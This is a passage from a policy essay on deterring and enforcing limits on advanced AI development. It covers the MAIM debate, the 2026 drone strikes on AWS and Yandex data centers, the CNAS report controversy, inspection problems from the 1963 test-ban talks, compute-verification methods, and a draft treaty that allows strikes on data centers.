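Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon disagrees, and he has the better case for the near future, because weapons take time to build even when an AI has designed them. He can't say much about what a far more capable system would invent, and he admits that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat his argument. His chapter also leaves aside the danger that an AI would act on its own. If he is right, a state has less reason to sabotage a rival out of fear of conquest, but it may still want to stop a system that its owner can't control.

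Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thinks its nuclear weapons will soon be useless may attack even if it is wrong. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring.

Mueller also doubts that China would want to strike. Its leaders might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. Destroying American laboratories would then undermine that plan. They might also doubt that Washington could make much military use of a system that a private company had built.

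According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading useful AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats it as an open question how far China is pursuing human-level AI.

If this reading of Beijing is correct, MAIM might not be mutual. China would have little reason to threaten an American recursion that it did not expect to be decisive. But it would notice American threats against its own data centers, and would probably see them as another attempt to hold China back. Beijing has rejected Amodei's much milder plan, which included chip controls. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones, and that attitudes toward sabotage will change as the stakes become clear. Beijing's view could change quickly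 if a recursion began to produce obvious results, but by then China might have little time to explain its red lines to Washington.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks, and stay close enough to the other in AI to avoid panic. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, and does not propose restricting the pace of progress.

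Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough gives one country control over another. If he is right, states lose little by renouncing sabotage, but if a recursion can produce a large lead within months, they will have promised not to use one of the few tools that could stop it.

His advice would also make a limit on training compute harder to enforce. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy them, but inspectors would then have trouble finding them too. Under MAIM, states would leave their data centers open to attack, which would keep them visible. A government that signed a compute agreement would want its data centers to be easy to inspect and hard to bomb, and neither proposal provides both.

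## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

When Yudkowsky proposed destroying rogue data centers in 2023, no country had deliberately attacked a commercial data center in wartime. By October 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine had all done so, and the United States and Israel had reportedly bombed data centers in Tehran. Although none of these attacks enforced a limit on AI, they are the best evidence of what a strike does to a large computing site and to the people who depend on it.

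### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS rents computing power and storage to other companies. Dennis Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers during a war. A drone also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* cites reports that it hit something nearby.

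According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), AWS confirmed that the strikes had damaged its buildings and interrupted their power, and that the fire suppression systems had then caused water damage. Banks and payment platforms lost services. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month later, and that Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. The digital rights group SMEX adds that Iran damaged AWS sites in Bahrain again in March and April.

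AWS groups its data centers into availability zones with separate power and networks, so that a customer can keep operating if one fails. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not restore one of its three UAE zones or any of its zones in Bahrain. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* reports that work on the other two UAE zones was still unfinished. But AWS said in a statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Only customers who had kept their data solely in the ruined zones lost it permanently.

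The attacks have also affected plans for new sites. Iran explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles, and the UAE is now reportedly reviewing the project. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the country is considering underground data centers. Brookings warns that even underground halls and air defenses may not reliably protect a site against a long campaign of cheap drones or attacks on its power supply. In October, Iran's security chief said that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

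### The strikes on Yandex

Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling the attacks a "mandatory digital detox". Ukrainian drones then hit data centers belonging to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google, in Sasovo on October 8, in Kaluga on October 9 and in the Vladimir region on October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites stopped operating, and the Kaluga site lost several modules. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the strikes a response to the Russian attacks.

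Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that the company's network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal and that it moved work to its other sites. Yandex had regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers but had not planned for losing half of them within four days, and the third strike used up its spare capacity. Russians could not order taxis or check their email, and banks and retailers that rented space from Yandex also had outages.

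A month later Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84 percent may be roughly 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. By October 26 the company had moved all three of its supercomputers to a new location. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has since made backups the default and opened new availability zones at secret sites.

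### What the attackers wanted

The questions used earlier to separate coercion from denial give mixed answers here, partly because the attackers gave more than one reason:

| Action | Stated or likely reason | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Iran hits AWS sites, March | Retaliation; alleged support for US forces from the Bahrain site | Punishment, and perhaps physical prevention |
| US and Israel reportedly bomb two Tehran data centers, March 5 | Response to the AWS strikes; one site reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards | Could be either |
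| Ukraine hits Yandex, October | Retaliation for strikes on Ukrainian data centers | Punishment, perhaps to deter more such strikes |
| Iran threatens Gulf data centers, October | To discourage a return to war | Deterrence by punishment |

Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If the site did, destroying it would have denied the United States that support whether or not Washington changed its policy. The Modern War Institute also interprets the strikes as a threat that Iran would hit more digital infrastructure if the other side did not meet its demands. The threat did not prevent attacks on Iran's own data centers. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the bombing of the Tehran sites as a response to the attacks on AWS.

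Iran's October warning is the clearest coercive threat in the table, because its condition is plain and its promise is implied. But it is an awkward threat, because those who would suffer most, Gulf governments and American companies, don't decide whether the war resumes. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes data centers as things that "can be held hostage", which fits the warning better than it fits the attacks in March.

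### What the strikes could and could not stop

A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a large AI data center costs billions. An attacker can shut down a cluster without hitting the chips by destroying its electrical transformers or cooling. An enforcer that knew where a large training cluster was and could reach it with drones or missiles could probably interrupt a training run.

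Keeping the run from resuming is harder, because an AI developer can go back to a saved copy of its model, much as Yandex's customers went back to their backups. The developer would still need chips. If it had none to spare and took six months to replace them, as experts expected at Yandex, the delay would be twice as long as a three-month run. But algorithms would also improve in that time. At sixfold a year, half a year's progress cuts the hardware needed by a factor of about 2.4, so a developer that had lost 30,000 chips could continue the run at its earlier pace after replacing only about 12,000 of them.

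Russia is in a worse position than most to do this, because Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips that it cannot easily replace. The supercomputers were also far too small to matter for a treaty. Udinmwen (2026), in *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration*, reports damage to machines of 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 160 years. Supercomputer ratings normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, and an A100 is up to 16 times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, but the run would still take about ten years.

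No one in 2026 had to search for a training project spread across many small sites, either. The Modern War Institute lists an eleven-gigawatt campus in Texas among the projects American companies are developing. The 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier draws about 42 megawatts, less than half a percent of that campus's power. The biggest data centers are the easiest to find and hit, so a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to put its forbidden run somewhere else.

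Ukraine attacked data centers inside Russia, a country with nuclear weapons, while Iran hit American property in the Gulf and not in the United States. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that a conventional strike on a data center need not end in nuclear war. But Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for more than four years, whereas a government that bombed a data center in China to enforce an agreement might be starting a war.

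### What the CNAS report recommended

The possibility of striking China became a public controversy in September 2026 because of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report CNAS had published on August 27. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs as well as humans on a wide variety of tasks. He assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed, without predicting when it would arrive, and asked how it might change the competition between the United States and China.

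The report's summary makes nine recommendations, including holding a "scenario exercise" on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI. The summary does not mention military strikes, and it argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, which weakens the case for going to war over it.

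The full report does discuss bombing, according to the Futurism article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Stokes added that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China.

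He went further at an online event on September 3, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking such measures. He compared this to the way policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and reasoned from the science to the policy. He was talking about preparation, and he acknowledged that a strike could lead to general war.

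### From an exercise to a threat

The South China Morning Post covered the event and the report together on September 4. Its headline was "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". In *Quick Luddite Notes*, ludditus copied it under the words "Look who wants to start another war!" The headline fairly represents the most alarming part of what Stokes had written and said, but it omits that the recommendation in his summary was an exercise. Futurism then placed his comparison with nuclear weapons directly after the report's sentences about bombing, as if he had written it there.

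Other outlets dropped the word "consider". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-written entry in its AI incidents monitor, presented the option as a proposal. The German site WinFuture ran *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) under a headline saying that the United States "should" bomb China's AGI data centers.

Chinese-language coverage changed the remark about intelligence in a similar way. The Taiwanese site yam News, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), said the intelligence was for judging whether extreme measures were necessary. The South China Morning Post said it was to "justify" them. The Shanghai news service 看看新闻, in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), said the Pentagon would need it to carry out the strikes. The overseas Chinese site 华侨网, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), described Stokes's discussion of preventive strikes with a verb that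 usually means "to threaten", though it acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy.

None of this coverage quotes a Chinese official replying to the report. The harshest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, who is now a commentator. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the region, and against the United States itself. He said that he did not want a war and was trying to deter one. Stokes had described physical prevention, and Hu answered with deterrence by punishment. (William Hartung, an American arms analyst, also called the idea of striking data centers over their possible future use reckless.)

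How much Beijing should worry about a plan depends on how often governments make plans they never intend to use. Suppose a Chinese analyst starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that Washington means to strike, and then learns that the Pentagon is rehearsing it. A government that meant to strike would certainly rehearse. The question is what a government with no such intention would do:

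| Chance that a government with no intention to strike would still rehearse | Analyst's new estimate that Washington means to strike |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 20% | 21% |

American officers plan for all sorts of wars, so they would probably expect others to read their rehearsal as in the first row. A Chinese analyst who has just watched the United States bomb Iran during negotiations may read it more as in the second. The same reasoning applies to a think tank report, although it is weaker evidence than a real rehearsal. Hu argued that Stokes's time in government was a reason to take him seriously.

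The plan's content made matters worse because the exercise started from China getting ahead. An exercise about enforcing a compute treaty would start from a limit that both countries had accepted, and China could stay out of trouble by observing it. Under this plan, China could avoid a strike only by staying behind, and even then it could not be sure, because the CNAS summary acknowledges that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor observable. In the decision rule, r is high, and nobody has explained how to lower it.

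The timing was also poor, because the two governments were preparing to hold their first formal talks on AI safety in mid-September, and Trump and Xi were due to meet on September 24. Keeping the planning secret would have avoided the headlines, but a leak would have been more alarming than a published report. A treaty's members would have the same problem if they rehearsed enforcement against each other, though they could cite the rule they were rehearsing to enforce.

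### Recognizing an enforcement strike

There was probably never much of a norm protecting data centers in particular. The law of war protects them as it protects other civilian property, unless they contribute effectively to military action and destroying them offers a definite military advantage. Many now serve armed forces as well as banks and shops, which is why The Intercept (2026) asked whether bombing them had become fair game. Until 2026, their main protection was the lack of any precedent for attacking them. The attacks that year removed it, so threats to hit data centers, including the kind MAIM relies on, are now easier to believe.

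The wartime attacks do not make a peacetime strike legal, however. Ukraine was already at war with Russia when it bombed Yandex. An enforcer would be using force against a country it was at peace with, so it would need a justification under the UN Charter, as Israel did after Osirak.

The attacks also make an enforcement strike easier to mistake for the start of a larger attack. Before 2026, a government that lost only a data center to a foreign missile might have guessed that the attacker objected to what was inside. Because Iran hit AWS on the second day of a war, the same government would now have to consider that a larger attack was beginning, and it might have only hours to decide whether to strike back.

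An enforcer could announce its reasons and hit only the offending site, but the site might do more than train models. Two of the Yandex data centers handled both AI and ordinary cloud services. If an enforcer had bombed them over a forbidden training run, people left unable to pay for groceries would have had little reason to believe that the training run was the target.

Companies are learning to hide their data centers from attack. Yandex has good commercial reasons to keep its new sites secret, and a developer in the Gulf has good reasons to build underground. Before the wars, an undeclared or buried data center would have been fairly strong evidence that a state was cheating on a compute limit. Inspectors who find one now will also have to consider that its owner may have hidden it to protect it from drones.

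## The 1963 test ban talks and the problem of inspection

The fear that inspectors would help an enemy troubled American and Soviet negotiators long before anyone proposed inspecting data centers. They were trying to ban all nuclear weapons tests but could not agree on how to inspect for underground ones, so in 1963 they left those out and banned only the tests they could detect from a distance.

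### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States soon followed. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect. An underground test mainly produces a tremor, which seismologists at the time could not always tell from an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

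According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the American records, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three visits a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying. The numbers changed several times:

| Period | Western request per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the talks | About 20 | 3 |
| Summer 1962 | Still under discussion | 0 |
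| December 1962 | 8 to 10, by the American account | 2 to 4, which Moscow thought was the American figure |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| April 1963 | About 30 over seven years, by press accounts | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped, in favor of a partial ban | 0 |

The confusion in December came from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Khrushchev then wrote to President Kennedy accepting Dean's "offer" of two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide agreed. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) welcomed Khrushchev's proposals but corrected the figure. Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower figure.

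By the spring the gap looked small. A Western message to Khrushchev, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, said that the difference between three and seven inspections a year "should not be impossible to resolve". The compromise of 30 visits over seven years, reported in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, would have averaged just over four a year.

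Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither three nor seven was a seismologist's figure. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Some arithmetic shows how little the number of visits meant by itself. Suppose inspectors choose at random among the year's unidentified tremors, and that a visit to the site of a secret test always exposes it:

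| Unidentified tremors | Secret tests among them | Chance of catching at least one with 3 visits | With 7 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 50 | 5 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 70% |

In this example, seismologists who could explain 40 of the 50 tremors would help more than four extra visits. Real inspectors would do better than chance because they would pick the most suspicious tremors. The two sides discussed automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. Kennedy's scientists wanted many more than the two or three Khrushchev proposed, and Kennedy's science adviser warned that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes to do without visits.

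On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. When the final talks opened in Moscow on July 15, he confirmed that he would allow none. Ten days later the negotiators initialed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Because the treaty left out underground tests, it did not need the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

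Fear of spying may not have been the only obstacle, because a government that wants to keep testing can insist on a number of inspections that the other side will refuse. Many of Kennedy's military advisers wanted to keep testing, and a Soviet negotiator had justified his country's tests by saying that the United States was ahead. In 1962, Kennedy considered backing a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he expected Moscow to reject it and take the blame. In August 1963, the month the treaty was signed, American officials began preparing larger underground tests.

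### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that such failures generally happen because states don't want inspectors to learn about more than compliance. Weapons are expensive, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to build fewer. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why they don't, that each expects the other to cheat, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting in enough inspectors. In their model, if inspection had no military side effects, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

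Take a state that has promised not to keep banned missiles in an underground store, which also holds missiles that the agreement allows. Cheating gains the state 60 if nobody notices and costs it 40 if somebody does, so it will comply only if its rival has at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. The rival would gain 100 by destroying the store, and any attack would cost it 50, so it will attack if its chance of success is above 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agreement can fail:

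| How far inspectors go | What they learn | Chance of catching cheating | Chance that an attack succeeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere; the rival uses satellites | Rough location | 20% | 20% | The owner cheats |
| To the entrances | Exact location | 40% | 40% | The owner cheats |
| Inside the perimeter | Defenses as well | 65% | 60% | The rival attacks |
| Into every room | Contents as well | 95% | 85% | The rival attacks |
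| To the entrances, with a sensor that recognizes only banned missiles | Exact location, and whether a banned missile passes | 80% | 40% | The agreement holds |

In the first four rows, any inspection thorough enough to prevent cheating also reveals enough to make an attack worthwhile. The owner can foresee this and will refuse to let inspectors past the entrances, even if it has no banned missiles. In the rule for when a state holds back, inspection raises p, the chance of punishment after cheating, but it can also raise r, the chance of harm despite compliance.

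The trade-off is worse when inspectors have to look closely and when the owner keeps other secrets in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare making nuclear material with turning it into a bomb. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few. Bomb work is small, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. The 2015 deal with Iran therefore provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but no such access to military bases, where inspectors might have learned things that would help an enemy choose targets.

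Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, which had also been responsible for hiding weapons, but Saddam had grounds to keep them out, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusal as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

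Negotiators have sometimes found a way around the problem of inspection. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because nobody could build one in secret. Britain resisted inspection of its other forces partly because it didn't want France to see how low its stocks were. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one missile plant that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

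The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that arming, because the governments had other reasons to arm. The best evidence for the theory is that the same governments accepted inspection once it revealed less.

### Where AI chips fit

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 military technologies on two scales to explain why some are harder to inspect than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors are likely to see.

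| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreement possible with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with close inspection | Satellites, cyber weapons: the "dead zone" |

Agreements failed in almost every case in the dead zone. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said the Shuttle would never be used as a weapon but struggled to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

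AI chips belong in the same corner of the table, because armies and ordinary businesses use identical chips for a great many purposes.

A limit on training compute avoids part of the problem because it applies to any run above the cap, whether the military or a company ordered it, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. They do have to tell one huge training run from thousands of smaller jobs, which they can't do by looking at the building. Governments could also limit what else inspectors see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. A campus that only trained models would be more like a reactor, because close inspection would reveal little about the rest of the country. This separation would become harder to arrange as training needed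 fewer chips.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. They argue that nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft, whereas inspectors of advanced AI models would probably need to see the models' algorithms, training data and planned uses. This objection is strong against rules about what a model can do but weaker against a limit on the number of operations in a training run, since inspectors might be able to check that number without seeing the rest.

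One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable, for example by requiring watermarks or distinct hardware. Outsiders would have to follow the same standards to buy advanced military AI. Companies might join to avoid losing customers, much as American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

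The cartel would not replace a compute limit, because it would do nothing about a civilian company that trained a system nobody could control. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that it could work only if a state that cheated could not quickly gain a large advantage, and many supporters of compute limits fear that a cheater could.

### What a register and a log would reveal

Inspectors enforcing a compute limit would need a register of data centers, their chips and their power supplies. An air force planning to destroy a country's computing would want the same list. The largest campuses are already known, but the register would add smaller sites and show which ones could take over if others failed. With such a register, Ukraine could have picked the three Yandex sites whose loss would have done the most damage.

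Logs of what the chips did could be just as sensitive. A complete record of a training run includes the code, the data and saved copies of the model, so a rival that obtained it would not need to train its own model. Even a summary of the chips and hours used might let a competitor estimate when the next model will arrive, or reveal that a defense ministry had suddenly started running its chips overnight.

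Daley warns that better analysis would make this problem worse, because AI tools that help inspectors find a hidden run in the logs would also help them infer other secrets. If the operator gives inspectors less data, some uncertainty remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

Inspection would expose the United States and China to different losses. Coe and Vaynman expect it to harm an open society less, because much of what inspectors would see is already public. American newspapers and local officials discuss new data centers in detail, while China's government conceals more, so Beijing might worry more about the register. Washington might worry more about the logs, because American companies have better models to steal.

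### Checks that reveal only the answer

Engineers are trying to build the equivalent of the missile sensor for data centers. The location check on exported chips described earlier already works somewhat like this, since it shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. A check on training could combine three steps:

1. While the chips work, the operator saves detailed records and gives inspectors only a digital fingerprint of them, a short string of characters. Inspectors can't reconstruct the records from the fingerprint, but if the operator later changes the records, the fingerprint will no longer match.
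2. Inspectors count the chips and read the power meters to estimate how much work the data center did. The jobs the operator has declared must add up to roughly that amount. If the meters imply 10²⁶ operations and the declared jobs account for only 6 × 10²⁵, the operator has to explain the other 4 × 10²⁵.
3. Inspectors pick pieces of the declared work at random. A small, sealed group of computers that both governments have examined repeats each piece from the saved records, and tells the inspectors only whether the result matches.

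Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. If an operator had disguised 10 percent of it, and repeating any disguised piece would expose it, 30 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. The three technical ones are security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and ordinary spying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices that could confirm how much compute and data a training run used, and how large the model was, while keeping the rest private.

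The technical checks were far from ready when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Engineers had not built or stress-tested many of them, and a determined state could probably have evaded those based on chips and sensors. Repeating an AI job does not always produce exactly the same result, so an honest operator might fail a check. Operators who wanted to cheat might also design code and data to pass. Each government would also need to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the equipment. In August 2026 Daley was still describing chips that can verify how they are used as a step beyond ordinary logs.

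An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on simpler methods. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes people for talking to foreigners. Inspectors would also need them to find secret data centers, because they can only install sensors in buildings they know about.

### Fewer guesses, more trust

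Good inspection would reduce the false alarms that come with spying, because the owner of a data center could show that its chips had stayed within the limit. It would also make clear to both sides what evidence would justify action.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could also treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, much like the red line for closed data centers discussed under MAIM. Under such a rule, a government in Saddam's position would look guilty even if it had not broken the limit.

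Inspection also gives the enforcer knowledge that it could misuse. Suppose a compliant state has a 30 percent chance of being attacked by mistake without inspectors and a 5 percent chance with them. Inspection makes the state safer only if the chance that the enforcer uses what it learns for some other attack is less than about 25 percent. A state that trusts the enforcer's restraint would accept inspection, but Iran, which has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites since 2025, probably would not. Checks that reveal only whether a state kept the rule would help, because they reduce mistaken attacks without giving an attacker much other information.

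The United States and China could each hold the other's register, and each would then have to expect retaliation against its own data centers if it misused the information. A smaller country inspected by both would have no such protection. Even an international inspectorate would reassure that country only if it believed that neither power had spies on the staff, as the CIA had among the inspectors in Iraq.

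## A draft treaty limiting training compute and how it would be enforced

No international agreement limits training compute as of December 2026. The September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended with plans for more talks on AI but no binding commitments, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither government has explained how this would work.

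Researchers at MIRI have nevertheless written the full text of a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. (Abecassis also wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM.) They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, but their draft is still useful because it specifies what members could do to a violator.

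### The limits and who controls them

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run used as an example so far. DeepSeek's V3 already exceeds this limit, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of 2025. People could keep running these models but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

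Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the data center, would then have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so their draft treaty limits training compute instead. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for improvements in algorithms.

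An Executive Council would run the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would keep the records, organize inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members accepted it.

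Inspecting a site suspected of hiding chips would also require the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets each of them run its own intelligence effort and gives both everything the technical body learns.

### Control over the chips

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a data center that its government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Members have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. After that, they must give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and they must count broken chips as working until inspectors have overseen their destruction.

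Under the draft treaty, owners keep their chips and can run existing models on them. Inspectors monitor how the chips are used, with help from cameras and power meters. If the inspectors can't tell whether a cluster is training a forbidden model, its operator has to switch it off.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect governments to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day but to need about two years to register all clusters down to 16 chips.

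Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The small number of suppliers makes this more practical. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. But China's own chip industry is growing.

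Members could sell each other chips fairly freely. They would need approval from both the United States and China to sell each other chipmaking machines, because a state that bought the machines and then left the treaty could go on making chips for years. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. The council could also cap how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent stockpiling.

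A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and its chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons. A government leaving to build advanced AI would be unlikely to give up its chips voluntarily, so in practice the rule would give the other members a year's warning and a clear reason to act.

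### What members could do to a violator

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to provide within five days. If that failed, the council could order more monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions.

The draft goes further than most arms control treaties. A single member may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centers, if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the rules. The member should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency.

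The provisions use different kinds of pressure:

| Provision | Who faces it | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters only in declared data centers, with inspectors | Members | Deterrence by denial |
| Switching off chips that inspectors can't monitor | Members | Physical prevention |
| No chips or chipmaking machines for non-members | Non-members | Physical prevention, and compellence because supplies begin once a state joins |
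| Legal penalties for forbidden research | Individual researchers | Deterrence by punishment |
| Trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans | Any violator | Deterrence by punishment while threatened, compellence once imposed with an offer of relief |
| Sabotage, seizure or bombing of chips | Any violator | Physical prevention, and compellence if the attacks continue until the state surrenders other chips |
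| Giving up chips before leaving | Departing members | Physical prevention, backed by a threat of force |

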